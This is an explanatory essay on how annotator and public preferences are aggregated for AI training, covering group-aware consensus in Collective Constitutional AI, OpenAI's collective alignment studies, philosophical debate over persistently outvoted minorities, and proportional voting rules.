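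Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on real labels, using an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The two standards conflict on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one on 52.4 per cent of jailbreaks. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so on 3.7 per cent, and one trained on the pooled labels did so on 25.1 per cent.

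Pooling therefore produced a mixture of the two standards. The pooled reward model chose the response annotators found more helpful 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for the model trained on helpfulness alone, so it still learned most of the helpfulness standard. But the two sets of labels were equal in size, and they conflicted because annotators had been given different instructions, not because they held different values. Neither experiment included a true minority or trained a policy, the stage at which, by the calculation, a minority's share could fall from 30 per cent to almost nothing.

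## What happens when people vote on an AI system's principles

A developer can also let people vote on written principles, which settles some disagreements before training starts. Suppose voters fall into two opinion groups, one with 65 per cent of voters and the other with 35 per cent, and the developer adopts every principle that more than half of voters support. A principle passes if about 77 per cent of the larger group backs it, even if nobody in the smaller group does. But a principle backed by 95 per cent of the smaller group still needs support from about a quarter of the larger group. When the members of each group vote together, the smaller group loses every vote on which the two groups disagree, as the three annotators do in the family example.

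The best-documented real vote on an AI system's principles took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The method, called Collective Constitutional AI, used a rule other than majority voting. Its designers and a later critic disagree about whether it still let the majority decide.

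### How Collective Constitutional AI chose its principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used a sample of 1,002 adults meant to represent the United States by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced confused answers. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements and can add their own.

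The researchers supplied 21 example statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals they thought could not be carried out through a constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

Polis then grouped participants who voted alike. It used principal components analysis to place each participant on a two-dimensional map based on their votes, and k-means clustering to group those who were close together. This produced two groups, with 708 and 386 members in the raw data, or about 65 and 35 per cent. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) explains that the total exceeds 1,002 because the researchers had not yet removed invalid participants.

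Instead of counting all the votes together, the researchers gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus (GAC). For a statement s and two groups A and B, the score is

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

The score is the product of one probability per group, each an estimate of how likely a randomly chosen member of that group is to vote "agree". The score is 1 if everyone in every group agrees and 0 if there is any group in which nobody agrees.

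The researchers ranked the statements by score and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, which set the effective score threshold at 0.723. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they had a constitution of 75 principles.

### A veto for each group

Four invented statements show how this rule differs from a majority vote. The overall figures are calculated as if one group made up 65 per cent of the voters and the other 35 per cent.

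| Agreement in larger group | Agreement in smaller group | Overall agreement | Majority vote | GAC score | Result at 0.723 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 72% | Adopted | 0.285 | Rejected |
| 20% | 95% | 46% | Rejected | 0.19 | Rejected |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | Adopted | 0.64 | Rejected |
| 90% | 85% | 88% | Adopted | 0.765 | Adopted |

The first statement would pass easily in a majority vote, but it is left out of the constitution because too few people in the smaller group support it. Almost everyone in the smaller group supports the second statement, but it fails under both rules. Each group can therefore block principles that only the other group supports.

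Because no probability exceeds 1, a statement's score can't be higher than the level of agreement in either group. Every adopted statement therefore needed at least 72.3 per cent agreement in both groups, or about 85 per cent in each if the levels were equal. A group could block a statement without opposing it. If 30 per cent of its members voted "pass / unsure" and the rest agreed, the score could not exceed 0.7, which is below the 0.723 cutoff.

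The score ignores group size. A statement supported by 95 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller group scores the same as one with those figures reversed. This gives the smaller group much more power than it would have under a head count, but only to block principles.

Suppose the members of each group all vote the same way, and the two groups disagree about 100 proposed principles. The larger group wants 65 of them and the smaller group wants the other 35. Majority voting adopts the 65 and rejects the 35, so the smaller group loses on all 100. Group-aware consensus rejects all 100. The smaller group's win rate rises from zero to 65 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the larger group, but all of its wins are rejections, and it still gets none of the principles it wanted.

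A proportional rule, by contrast, lets a cohesive group decide a share of issues close to its share of people. Under such a rule, the smaller group would decide about 35 of the 100 contested issues, and it could use some of those decisions to adopt principles that the larger group opposes.

### The dispute over majority rule

The legal researcher Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". He argues that the principles most participants chose would govern the model even for users who disagreed with them. He also writes that the majority won on divisive statements and that the smaller group's values were left out of the constitution. Huang and colleagues, however, say their scoring rule helps to protect against the "tyranny of the majority".

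The formula supports Huang and colleagues on the main point. No statement could enter the constitution on the larger group's votes alone, however large that group was. Caputo, who wrote the essay in spring 2024, cites Anthropic's 2023 account instead of the paper that gives the formula. But Anthropic had already reported in that account that the researchers kept statements that passed a threshold of consensus within both groups.

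The published constitution also contradicts the claim that the majority won on divisive statements, if winning means having a principle adopted. According to Caputo, the two groups strongly disagreed about whether AI should put the collective good before individual preferences or rights. Huang and colleagues report that they excluded both that statement and the opposing statement, which put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare, for lack of consensus between the groups.

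Both of these statements were among the eight that the researchers had marked as potentially controversial in their own list of 21 examples. The other six concerned conspiracy theories, non-Western perspectives, marginalised communities, historical injustices, free speech and democracy. Only one of the eight, which opposed endorsing conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart among the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. Some of the others may have failed because few people in either group liked them, but the resulting constitution contains little about the subjects that the researchers expected to divide people.

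The constitution contains what the two groups had in common. Caputo is right that it leaves out the smaller group's distinctive values, but it also leaves out the larger group's.

The majority also stayed in control in one sense, because every adopted principle would have passed a majority vote too. The lowest overall agreement an adopted statement could have is about 82 per cent, if everyone in the smaller group and 72.3 per cent of the larger group agree. Compared with a majority vote, group-aware consensus removed some principles and added none. This only partly helps a group whose main complaint is that it never gets what it wants.

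### What happens when the constitution is silent

A veto over a principle helps a group only if the group is better off without that principle. If the smaller group wants a principle about marginalised communities and the larger group doesn't, leaving it out gives the larger group what it wants. As with the eight-vote threshold discussed earlier, a rule that makes proposals harder to pass favours whoever prefers the outcome when none passes.

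An AI model's answers can still favour one side on a subject that its constitution leaves out. Suppose the ten annotators in the family example voted under group-aware consensus, with the seven and the three as separate groups. The principle "prefer the response that supports the user's own plans" would score 1 × 0, and the opposite principle would score 0 × 1, so the constitution would contain neither. The model would still have to answer the question about ageing parents, and other parts of its training would shape the answer.

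In Collective Constitutional AI, those other parts included human feedback on how helpful responses were. The researchers used the same feedback data for both the model trained on the public's constitution and the one trained on Anthropic's. If the people who supplied such data also preferred the advice about the user's plans by 7 to 3, pooling their feedback would bring back the preference that the minority had just vetoed.

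General principles can also hide a disagreement. Under the public constitution, the model should choose the response that "most respects human autonomy", which seems to favour the user's own plans, but it should also favour responses that help "communities flourish together", which might support the parents. The feedback model has to interpret these phrases in each case, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model. Caputo argues that a model interprets vague principles according to its training data, where more common views have more influence.

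On survey questions, the answers of the model trained on the public constitution were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every American political group than the answers of the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think this is because the first model more often declined to give an opinion, probably due to the public's principles about being unbiased. That would be an even-handed result, since no group got a model that represented its opinions.

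But Anthropic reported that both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. Since the models had different constitutions, this suggests that the lean came from something else in their training, and that a vote on principles can leave existing leanings in place. The two constitutions did overlap by about half, though, so the lean could also have come from the principles they shared.

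Caputo proposes adding higher-order principles for when a model should protect minority views, much as constitutional rights limit what a majority can do. This could help if the model applied these principles well, but he acknowledges that it isn't clear how developers should put them into models. People would also have to agree on which views deserve this protection, and choosing who decides that raises much the same problem.

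### Who gets a veto

Under group-aware consensus, only the groups that the clustering finds have a veto. Imagine 1,000 voters in clusters of 650 and 350, and suppose 100 of them object to a principle that everyone else supports. Whether they can block it depends on which cluster they belong to:

| Where the 100 objectors are | Agreement in larger cluster | Agreement in smaller cluster | GAC score | Result at 0.723 |
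|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the larger cluster | 85% | 100% | 0.85 | Adopted |
| Half in each | 92% | 86% | 0.79 | Adopted |
| All in the smaller cluster | 100% | 71% | 0.71 | Rejected |
| In a third cluster of their own | 100% in both original clusters | | 0 | Rejected |

In the last row, the objectors' own cluster adds a third probability, which is zero, so the whole score is zero. The same 100 people can have a complete veto or none, even when every vote on the principle stays the same.

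The evidence on annotators showed that people who vote alike may share no demographic trait. Polis can find such a group because it clusters people by their votes, while sorting them by age, race or gender could miss it. But the clusters depend on votes across all the statements. A religious minority that agrees with everyone else about honesty, privacy and politeness, and differs only on a few questions about family, may not appear as a separate cluster even if those questions matter most to it.

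K-means clustering also divides people into groups even when there are no clear gaps between them, so a smaller cluster isn't necessarily a persistent minority. The two groups in this vote agreed on a great deal. The median score was 0.70, which means that about half of the statements had the support of at least 70 per cent of each group. A score above 0.5 requires majority support in both groups, so the groups' most common answers differed on fewer than half of the statements.

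Huang and colleagues also measured how evenly the votes divided. Their polarisation index is 1 minus the difference between the share of people who agreed and the share who disagreed, so it is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity. The median was 0.25, equivalent to a split of 87.5 to 12.5 per cent if nobody passed. They take this as a sign that public input could transcend partisan divides. The low median could also reflect how general many statements were, since few people would vote against an AI being "as truthful as possible". Participants might have disagreed more about specific answers.

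### A threshold borrowed from another document

The threshold of 0.723 determined how strong each group's veto was, but Huang and colleagues chose it for a different reason. They wanted the public's constitution to contain as many ideas as Anthropic's, which had 95 by their count, to make training more likely to work and the two models easier to compare. They acknowledge that there was no true reference point for the number.

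If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, the researchers would have gone further down the list and each group's veto would have been weaker. With a threshold of 0.25, the statement that 95 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller group support would have passed. The number of groups also affects how much agreement a statement needs. If all groups agree equally, a score of 0.723 requires 85 per cent agreement in each of two groups, or 90 per cent in each of three.

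Many statements scored so close to the threshold that chance could decide whether they passed. If participants had spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement would have received about 139 votes, including about 49 from the smaller group. For a statement with 85 per cent support in both groups, the standard error of the score would then be about 0.05, more than twice the gap between the median score and the threshold. Polis does not spread votes evenly, so some scores were more reliable than this and others less.

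The researchers also reduced the influence of popular ideas by merging duplicates. Participants had submitted many versions of some ideas, such as being unbiased, and Anthropic thought that keeping them all would in some sense have "better preserved majority opinions". Merging them meant that an idea proposed by several people counted only once, but it also meant that all the principles counted equally in training, however strongly people felt about them.

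Huang and colleagues mention that they could instead have kept every statement and made the training process draw on higher-scoring ones more often. A principle that one group disliked would then have had a small influence instead of none. But this would still not give the smaller group its share of influence, because a principle that only that group wanted would score low and the training process would seldom use it.

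### Later exercises in public input

The Collective Intelligence Project later used group-aware consensus with other communities, including Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning to society after long prison sentences. The project's *Community Models* states openly that one group can veto a statement by strongly dissenting, even if most other people support it. All three communities finished their constitutions, but their members made little use of the resulting chatbots.

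One reason was that people could get much of what they wanted from an ordinary chatbot by telling it what they needed. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that collective decisions matter more when individuals can't adjust a system for themselves, as when a hospital uses AI to decide which patients to treat first. A minority's lack of influence over the principles would also do more harm in those cases, because its members couldn't tell the system to treat them differently.

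OpenAI handled disagreement differently in *Collective alignment* (2025), a study of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, many of them on subjects where people's values differ. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and the researchers looked for places where its rankings differed from the participants'.

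On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Like an average win rate, this figure doesn't show whether most of the disagreement came from the same people.

The researchers focused on preferences that participants shared and turned them into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. No group of participants had a veto or a guaranteed share of the changes, because the company made the final decision and the process was not designed to represent minority preferences. OpenAI recognises that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone. It lists disagreement among participants as a subject for future research, and suggests that such work could define several defaults for people with different values. In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec*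 that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a further release from the same study, preserved much more of the disagreement. It contains criteria that participants rated or wrote for judging responses to 986 prompts. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for things a response should avoid. One version of the dataset, CoVal-full, keeps conflicting criteria and averages about 15 per prompt. The other, CoVal-core, keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt with high average ratings.

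One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny, the practice of a man having several wives, in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion is that the model should give Islamic context explaining why people accept the practice, and another is that it should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it. The core version includes neither criterion. Its criteria are a neutral tone, factual economic advantages, simple analogies and some mention of gender equality. As in Collective Constitutional AI, condensing the public's views removed both sides of a disagreement about religion.

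A minority that feels strongly can still win when ratings are averaged. If twelve participants rate a criterion at 2 and five rate it at −8, the average is about −0.9, and the five win. If the twelve rate it at 6 instead, the average is about 1.9, and the twelve win. So a cohesive minority still loses whenever the majority also cares enough. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

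The two versions ranked pairs of responses the same way about 90 per cent of the time. Both matched the participants' combined ranking on roughly three quarters of pairs, so the shorter core version seems to lose little. But the combined ranking mostly reflects more widely held views, so this test would show little loss even if the core version had dropped everything a small group cared about. A better test would compare each version with the rankings of people who often disagree with the rest.

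## Whether being always outvoted wrongs the people outvoted

Suppose a developer found that the same three annotators had voted together on every question about family and lost every time. The developer could reply that it had counted their votes the same as everyone else's. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. Su (2019), in *How to Justify Democracy to the “Constant Losers”*, describes two camps. Pure proceduralists think people are equals if the rules give each of them the same opportunity to influence decisions, whatever those decisions are. Moderate proceduralists accept this for most votes, but not when a group can predict its own defeat. One of them, Ben Saunders, compares majority voting in such cases to settling a disagreement with a biased coin.

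### Unlucky or powerless

An older answer, which goes back to the political theorist Brian Barry, is that people who always lose are unlucky but have as much power as anyone else. Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss his definitions in *Power and Luck*. Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying raises that probability. A person's power depends on how much opposition she could overcome if other people's preferences were different.

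If one of the seven annotators who always win did not vote, her side would still win 6 to 3, so her luck is 100 per cent and her decisiveness is zero. If one of the three who always lose did not vote, her side would still lose, 7 to 2, so her luck and her decisiveness are both zero. Neither annotator's vote changes the outcome, even though only the first ever gets what she wants. They also have equal power in Barry's sense, because each has one vote and could do the same with it if the other nine had different views.

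"Luck" seems an odd word for losing a thousand votes in a row. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, uses "systematic luck" for cases where the way society is organised gives some people what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund object that chance alone can't explain why the same people's interests keep matching the results. They add that talk of luck hides the political choices behind such patterns, citing Scandinavia, where social democratic politics produced a different distribution of income and welfare.

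Their point about chance only partly applies to Dowding, who thinks of systematic luck as closer to destiny than to accident. Their point about choices applies well to annotation, because the developer decided how many people to hire, where to find them and what to do with a 7 to 3 split. Even if the three annotators are only unlucky, their bad luck resulted from the developer's decisions, and they can ask the developer to justify those decisions.

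### The power of numbers

The political philosopher Arash Abizadeh denies that the two sides have equal power. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), he argues that defenders of majority rule overlook what he calls the power of numbers. A person has this power when others are disposed to act with her to get what she wants, even if she can't make them do anything. A voter has more of it if a majority tends to support whatever she supports over a broad range of issues.

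The argument relies on the idea that someone can help to cause a result without being necessary to it. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, imagines three assassins pushing a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot. Any two of them could do it, so no particular one is needed, yet each plainly helps to kill him. Similarly, each of the seven annotators helps to produce a 7 to 3 result that would have happened without her, while the three who are outvoted contribute nothing to it.

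If equal votes can leave some people with less power, equality may require departing from strict majority rule. Abizadeh concludes that democratic equality sometimes does require this, through institutions such as federalism. By the same reasoning, a developer that gave extra weight to the three annotators would be correcting an existing inequality.

### Three million voters

In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) test this argument on an extreme case. A society has 2,000,001 White voters and 1,000,000 Black voters, and regularly votes on whether to keep white supremacy. Every White voter always votes for it and every Black voter always votes against it, and everybody knows this will continue.

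No individual can change the result, so Ingham and Kolodny follow Abizadeh in giving partial credit to everyone on the winning side. In a smaller example, the score is the number of votes needed to win divided by the number the winning side received. In the large society, a White voter who votes for white supremacy would score 1,500,001/2,000,001, or about 0.75. A Black voter who switched sides would join a slightly larger majority and score 1,500,001/2,000,002, which is also about 0.75. Either would score zero by voting against it. Each voter therefore has the same two options, with almost the same effects.

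The scores differ more in a small panel. If ten annotators split seven to three and six votes are needed to win, a member of the majority scores 6/7, or 0.86, and a member of the minority would score 6/8, or 0.75, if she switched sides. But this gap shrinks as the pool grows, while a minority in a large pool is just as badly off, so the gap can't explain what is wrong with constant defeat.

This calculation changes one person's vote and holds the others fixed. To get Abizadeh's result, the other votes have to change too. One could defend his result by arguing that White voters vote alike because the same social forces shape their opinions. If one of them had voted against white supremacy, those forces would have been different, so the other White voters would have voted against it too and the first voter would still have won. A Black voter who changed her vote for a similar reason would still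 have lost, because other Black voters would have changed with her and White voters would have moved the opposite way.

### Praying for rain

Philosophers call this way of reasoning a backtracking counterfactual. To work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, you assume that whatever led to the action was different too. Ingham and Kolodny use an example to explain why this is the wrong way to measure power. Jones prays for rain after breakfast on exactly those mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Rain usually follows his prayers and seldom comes without them.

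Suppose Jones did not pray this morning and the day stayed dry. If he had prayed and the newspaper's forecast had been the same, the day would still have stayed dry, and it is sensible to hold the forecast fixed in this way. With backtracking, one would say instead that if he had prayed, it would have been because the newspaper forecast rain, so it probably would have rained. That would imply that Jones had the power to make it rain. Likewise, a White voter's choice is a good sign of how other White voters will vote, but it doesn't affect their votes.

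In another of their cases, a boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union, so nobody does. If we allow backtracking, then had a worker voted for the union, it would have been because there was no threat, so her colleagues would have voted for it too and it would have won. Each worker would then have the power, together with the others, to bring in the union. Ingham and Kolodny think it would be a cruel joke for the boss to tell a worker that she had this power.

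Abizadeh (2025) argues that people have power, and don't merely benefit, if the results vary with their preferences. A small business owner who can't relocate may enjoy low taxes because the government fears that other owners will leave. If all the owners, including him, later preferred higher taxes to pay for schools because they needed better-educated workers, the government would raise taxes, and he would again get what he wanted. By contrast, someone who enjoys clean tap water merely benefits, because the taps would still supply water if she came to prefer kombucha.

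One of the seven annotators would be like the business owner if something changed all seven minds about family advice. But if only she changed her mind, the model's advice would stay the same, and she would be like the person who wants kombucha. Calling her powerful assumes that the others would change with her, and Ingham and Kolodny reject that assumption. Their reply seems right about the power of one person's vote.

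It is less clear that their way of measuring power captures what members of a minority lack. In their example with five voters, voter 1 belongs to a minority and the other four to a majority. Voters 4 and 5 always oppose voter 1. Voters 2 and 3 usually side with them, but sometimes side with voter 1. If they do so 20 per cent of the time, the average scores on a measure that voter 1 wants to pass are as follows:

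| Voter | How often the voter's side loses | Score for voting for the measure | Score for voting against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, who wants it | 80% | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Voter 5, who opposes it | 20% | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Voter 1 has the higher score in both columns, so Ingham and Kolodny conclude that she has more power, although she is usually in the minority. But her high score of 0.68 comes from voting against something she wants, and an effective vote is little use to someone who can use it only by joining her opponents. If both voters vote for what they want, voter 1 scores 0.20 and voter 5 scores 0.60.

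### Who counts as a persistent minority

Abizadeh does not think that equality requires compensating libertarians or Bolsheviks for always being outnumbered. He therefore defines persistent minorities by their social position, such as language, ethnicity, race, class or region, rather than by their opinions.

Ingham and Kolodny reply that his argument does not support this restriction. Suppose a million people always vote as the Bolshevik leaders recommend, and two million always vote the opposite way. If one of the million had voted differently, it would have been because the leaders had changed their recommendation. The two million would then have switched too, and he would still have lost. So if backtracking is allowed, this voter lacks the power of numbers, just as Black voters do in the other example.

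This dispute matters for annotators, who may vote alike without sharing a demographic trait. If the three annotators share only their views about family, they do not meet Abizadeh's definition, however often they lose. Su would include groups that share only political convictions, such as a group of radical feminists, most of them prosperous professionals. But Su also requires that the group disagree with the majority on most issues and have a distinct view of what is good in life. Annotators who always lose votes about bullet points would not qualify, nor would the three if they usually win on questions that aren't about family.

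### Objections that do not depend on voting power

Ingham and Kolodny start from the intuition that each Black voter in their example has an objection. They suggest three other things the objection could rest on, without settling which is right.

One possible reason that being always outvoted wrongs Black voters is that they never get what they want while White voters always do. This reason applies directly to the three annotators, but it also applies to anyone who is always outvoted about bullet points, so it has to be supplemented with an account of which preferences matter. It also requires a standard for how often a group should win. Su lists three candidates: an equal share of wins for each group, a share in proportion to the group's size, or a guaranteed minimum. People who disagree about the original issues may well disagree about these standards too.

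The objection could instead be to the policies, because white supremacy would oppress Black people even if they had lost only one vote on it. On this view, the objection to a trained model depends on how it affects people. Unwelcome advice about ageing parents is a fairly mild harm. The low-income students in the earlier example, who might miss a Pell Grant because most customers preferred not to read about it, have a more serious complaint, and it would be just as serious if they had won every other vote.

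If White voters always outvote Black voters, White voters as a group decide every result, even if individuals on both sides have almost equal power. Ingham and Kolodny suggest that the balance of power between groups may matter in its own right in societies with a history of injustice against some of them. If so, a racial or religious minority among annotators would have a stronger claim to have been wronged than three people who happen to agree, even if both had lost the same votes.

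### What annotators are for

These arguments all concern citizens, who have a recognised claim to take part in governing themselves, and annotators may not have such a claim. Always being outvoted also means something different in each of the three roles Coyne describes.

Some annotators' job is only to apply the designers' judgement. OpenAI's researchers said that they were training InstructGPT to follow their own preferences, and they used 75 per cent agreement with themselves as a rough cut-off when choosing annotators. If the majority has understood what the designers want, an annotator who keeps being outvoted adds noise. If the outvoted annotators understand it better, majority voting makes a mistake, but the designers, not the outvoted annotators, fail to get the model they wanted.

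A developer can also treat annotators' votes as evidence, and what is lost when a group is outvoted then depends on what the votes are evidence of. On questions of fact, the jury theorem gives the developer some reason to follow the majority. But Coyne notes that people can sometimes foresee how a decision will harm them when outsiders cannot. If only a small group can recognise a particular harm, outvoting that group discards the best evidence available. Coyne adds that excluding a group from a community's judgements about facts may also be an injustice to the group's members, whose knowledge others ignore.

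If the developer wants evidence of what a community thinks, a majority label is the wrong record. Suppose 30 per cent of people find a joke offensive. A developer that records "not offensive" loses the fact it was trying to measure, so Coyne recommends recording the percentage. The main problem here is inaccuracy, which the developer could fix without giving the 30 per cent any power over the model.

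Fairness is the central question when annotators have authority, meaning that their decisions give the developer a reason to act whether or not those decisions are correct. Coyne doubts that a single annotator can have such authority. A group might, if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to give it a say. Coyne thinks choosing a voting rule for such a group requires further moral argument.

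There is no agreed standard for settling the question about ageing parents. For questions like this, Coyne thinks a developer may either apply its own judgement or give annotators authority. A company could answer the three annotators by stating openly that the model gives the advice the company thinks best. But it would be inconsistent if it chose annotators because they agreed with its researchers and then presented the results as the public's decision. Coyne warns that such a company would seem to share responsibility for the model's answers while keeping control of them.

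### When there are no other chances to win

Coyne remarks that majority rule gives losers a reason to accept the result, particularly when they have other chances to win. This remark concerns the authority role. Coyne cites an earlier article by Kolodny for the claim and names Abizadeh among the philosophers who doubt that majority rule gives losers such a reason.

If the three annotators have no other chances to win, the case for accepting the result is weaker but doesn't disappear. The developer still counted every vote equally, and the opposite decision would have disappointed more people. But the developer can no longer tell the three that they will get their turn. They would be accepting defeat on these questions without the seven ever having to do the same.

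The developer therefore needs a further reason for letting a head count settle every family question. It might argue that little is at stake, or that users can easily ask for different advice. Letting the three win every time instead would be even harder to justify to the other seven.

Stojanović (2026), in *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution*, replies to Abizadeh that frequent referendums would solve the problem, because everyone belongs to several groups and the members of any one group will therefore sometimes be in the majority. This argument ought to be especially promising for annotators, who vote on far more questions than citizens do. But more votes help the three only if they win on other subjects and those wins matter to them.

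Whether wins on humour or length can make up for losses on family depends partly on how bad the losses are. According to Su, the philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks that constant losers suffer a general alienation because they can't recognise themselves as equal members of their community. Su thinks someone who loses on only a few policies is not in that position. This makes the three annotators' complaint weaker than the Black voters' complaint in the plebiscite. But if the annotators care far more about family than style, a high win rate across all issues does little to answer their complaint.

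Su's remedy is to give persistent minorities a real say in public discussion, so that they can try to persuade the majority and hear its reasons. Annotation offers little of this, because choosing one of two responses gives nobody else a reason to reconsider.

### Annotators and users

The votes that the three annotators lose mostly affect other people. An annotator may never use the model she helped to train. A user who shares her views had no vote to lose, but receives the advice that the seven preferred.

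Giving annotators equal votes therefore does not answer her complaint. The developer would have to say that the annotators voted on her behalf, which is plausible only if they represented people like her. That is close to Coyne's condition for authority, and the InstructGPT contractors did not meet it.

Suppose no user shares the views of the three annotators. The annotators would still lose every vote, but users would get the advice they want, and the annotators would probably not be seriously wronged unless the developer had promised them a say. Now suppose that 30 per cent of users hold a view that no annotator holds. Nobody loses a vote, yet these users are as badly off as if annotators who shared their view had always lost. Users are therefore the ones who can complain about the model's answers. Annotators can complain separately about their lack of influence only if the developer gave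 them authority.

Users also differ from citizens. As Su explains, one reason pure proceduralists care so much about equal influence is that the state enforces its laws and people can't opt out of them. A chatbot user can ask for a different kind of advice or try another company's model. This weakens her complaint, though other models may give the same advice if their annotators come from a population with the same majority. She also can't ask for another answer unless she knows it exists. A patient in the earlier hospital example has neither option, so his position is much closer to a citizen's.

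None of this makes the seven annotators blameworthy, since they only answered the questions put to them. Abizadeh suspects that people who have power only because others share their preferences are not proper targets of resentment, although one might still ask them to help prevent the harm. A user who always gets the majority's advice should complain to the developer, which chose the annotators and the rule for combining their answers.

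## Whether other aggregation rules give the group a share, and at what cost

Several rules would give a permanently outvoted group some wins, but all of them would leave the majority worse off in some way. Suppose the same 70 per cent of annotators vote together on each of ten issues, and the other 30 per cent vote together against them.

| Rule | Issues the larger group wins | Issues the smaller group wins | Average win rate, contested issues |
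|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 10 | 0 | 70% |
| Proportional rule | 7 | 3 | 58% |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Under the proportional rule, 70 per cent of people win seven issues and 30 per cent win three, so the average win rate is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. Each issue that passes from the larger group to the smaller one lowers the average by 4 percentage points. With two united groups, a proportional split lowers the average by at most 12.5 points compared with majority rule, and the drop is largest when the groups divide 75 to 25. The drop over all issues is smaller when the groups mostly agree. If they contest only a fifth of all issues, the average win rate falls from 94 to 91.6 per cent.

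These averages count every win equally, however much the issue matters to each side. For example, if a win is worth 1 to each of 100 annotators, except that a win on any of three family issues is worth 3 to each of the 30 in the minority, majority voting produces a total benefit of 700. If the minority wins the three family issues, the total rises to 760, but if it wins three other issues instead, the total falls to 580. The average win rate is 58 per cent in both of these cases. In general, giving an issue to a 30 per cent minority raises the total whenever its members care more than 7/3 times as much about the issue as the majority's members do.

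### Taking earlier results into account

Chandak and colleagues study rules for a series of decisions by the same voters. One of them, Sequential Phragmén, adapts a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing the Swedish parliament. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which the supporters of the winning answer share. The developer picks the answer that would leave its supporters' loads at the lowest level if it won. People who have won a lot carry a high load, so they gradually lose priority.

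If an answer's supporters all have the same load, their new load is the current one plus 1 divided by the number of supporters. If their loads differ, the new load goes first to those who have least, as water fills the lowest part of a basin. With seven annotators against three on ten issues, the calculation runs as follows:

| Issue | Load of the seven if they win | Load of the three if they win | Winner |
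|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | The seven |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | The seven |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.33 | The three |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.67 | The seven |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | The seven |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.67 | The three |
| 7 | 0.71 | 1.00 | The seven |
| 8 | 0.86 | 1.00 | The seven |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| 10 | Depends on issue 9 | Depends on issue 9 | Whichever side lost the tie |

The result is 7 to 3, and the developer doesn't need to be told which annotators form a group or know in advance what the later issues will be.

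The rule has a serious limitation for a group like the three annotators because it counts their agreement with the majority as winning. Suppose all ten annotators agree on 800 issues out of 1,000 and split seven to three on the other 200. Chandak and colleagues prove that a group with 30 per cent of the voters, who always agree with one another, will approve of at least 30 per cent of the decisions. The three already approve of 80 per cent, so the guarantee doesn't entitle them to win any of the contested issues. Each unanimous decision also puts most of its load on the voters carrying less, which erases the three's priority. They can win a contested issue only when at least three contested issues come in a row.

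Proportional Approval Voting, another of the rules, scores a person's first win 1, their second ½, their third ⅓ and so on, and the developer picks the set of decisions with the highest total score. Applied to the ten contested issues alone, it also gives a 7 to 3 result. Applied to all 1,000 issues, it gives the three none of the contested ones, and it would start to give them some only if contested issues made up more than about 57 per cent of the total. Both rules in effect treat wins on some subjects as making up for losses on others, as the defenders do. A developer who rejects that view has to apply the rules to the contested issues alone, which is easy when all the other issues are unanimous but harder when members of both groups sometimes disagree with their own group.

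Chandak and colleagues tested these proportional rules against approval voting, which picks the answer with the most support each time and amounts to majority voting when there are two answers. In one simulation, a third of the voters clustered around one point on a map of opinions and two thirds around another. Under approval voting, the least satisfied quarter of voters often approved of almost no decisions. They did much better under the proportional rules, though average satisfaction was somewhat lower.

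On real ballots from California and Colorado, Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than approval voting, with almost the same average. Real voters are less united than the two groups in the example, and many districts may also split more evenly. When two united groups split 51 to 49, proportionality lowers average satisfaction by less than one percentage point.

The Moral Machine experiment used models of 197 countries as voters. For each of 100 decisions, every model approved its favourite among 100 possible outcomes. Chandak and colleagues also trained one combined model on an equal number of answers from each country. It made the same choice as approval voting 84 per cent of the time, although one might expect equal samples to produce a compromise between countries. All the proportional rules left the least satisfied quarter of countries better off. But the researchers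 picked outcomes that the countries disagreed about, because randomly chosen ones produced very similar preferences. The experiment therefore exaggerates how much the choice of rule usually matters.

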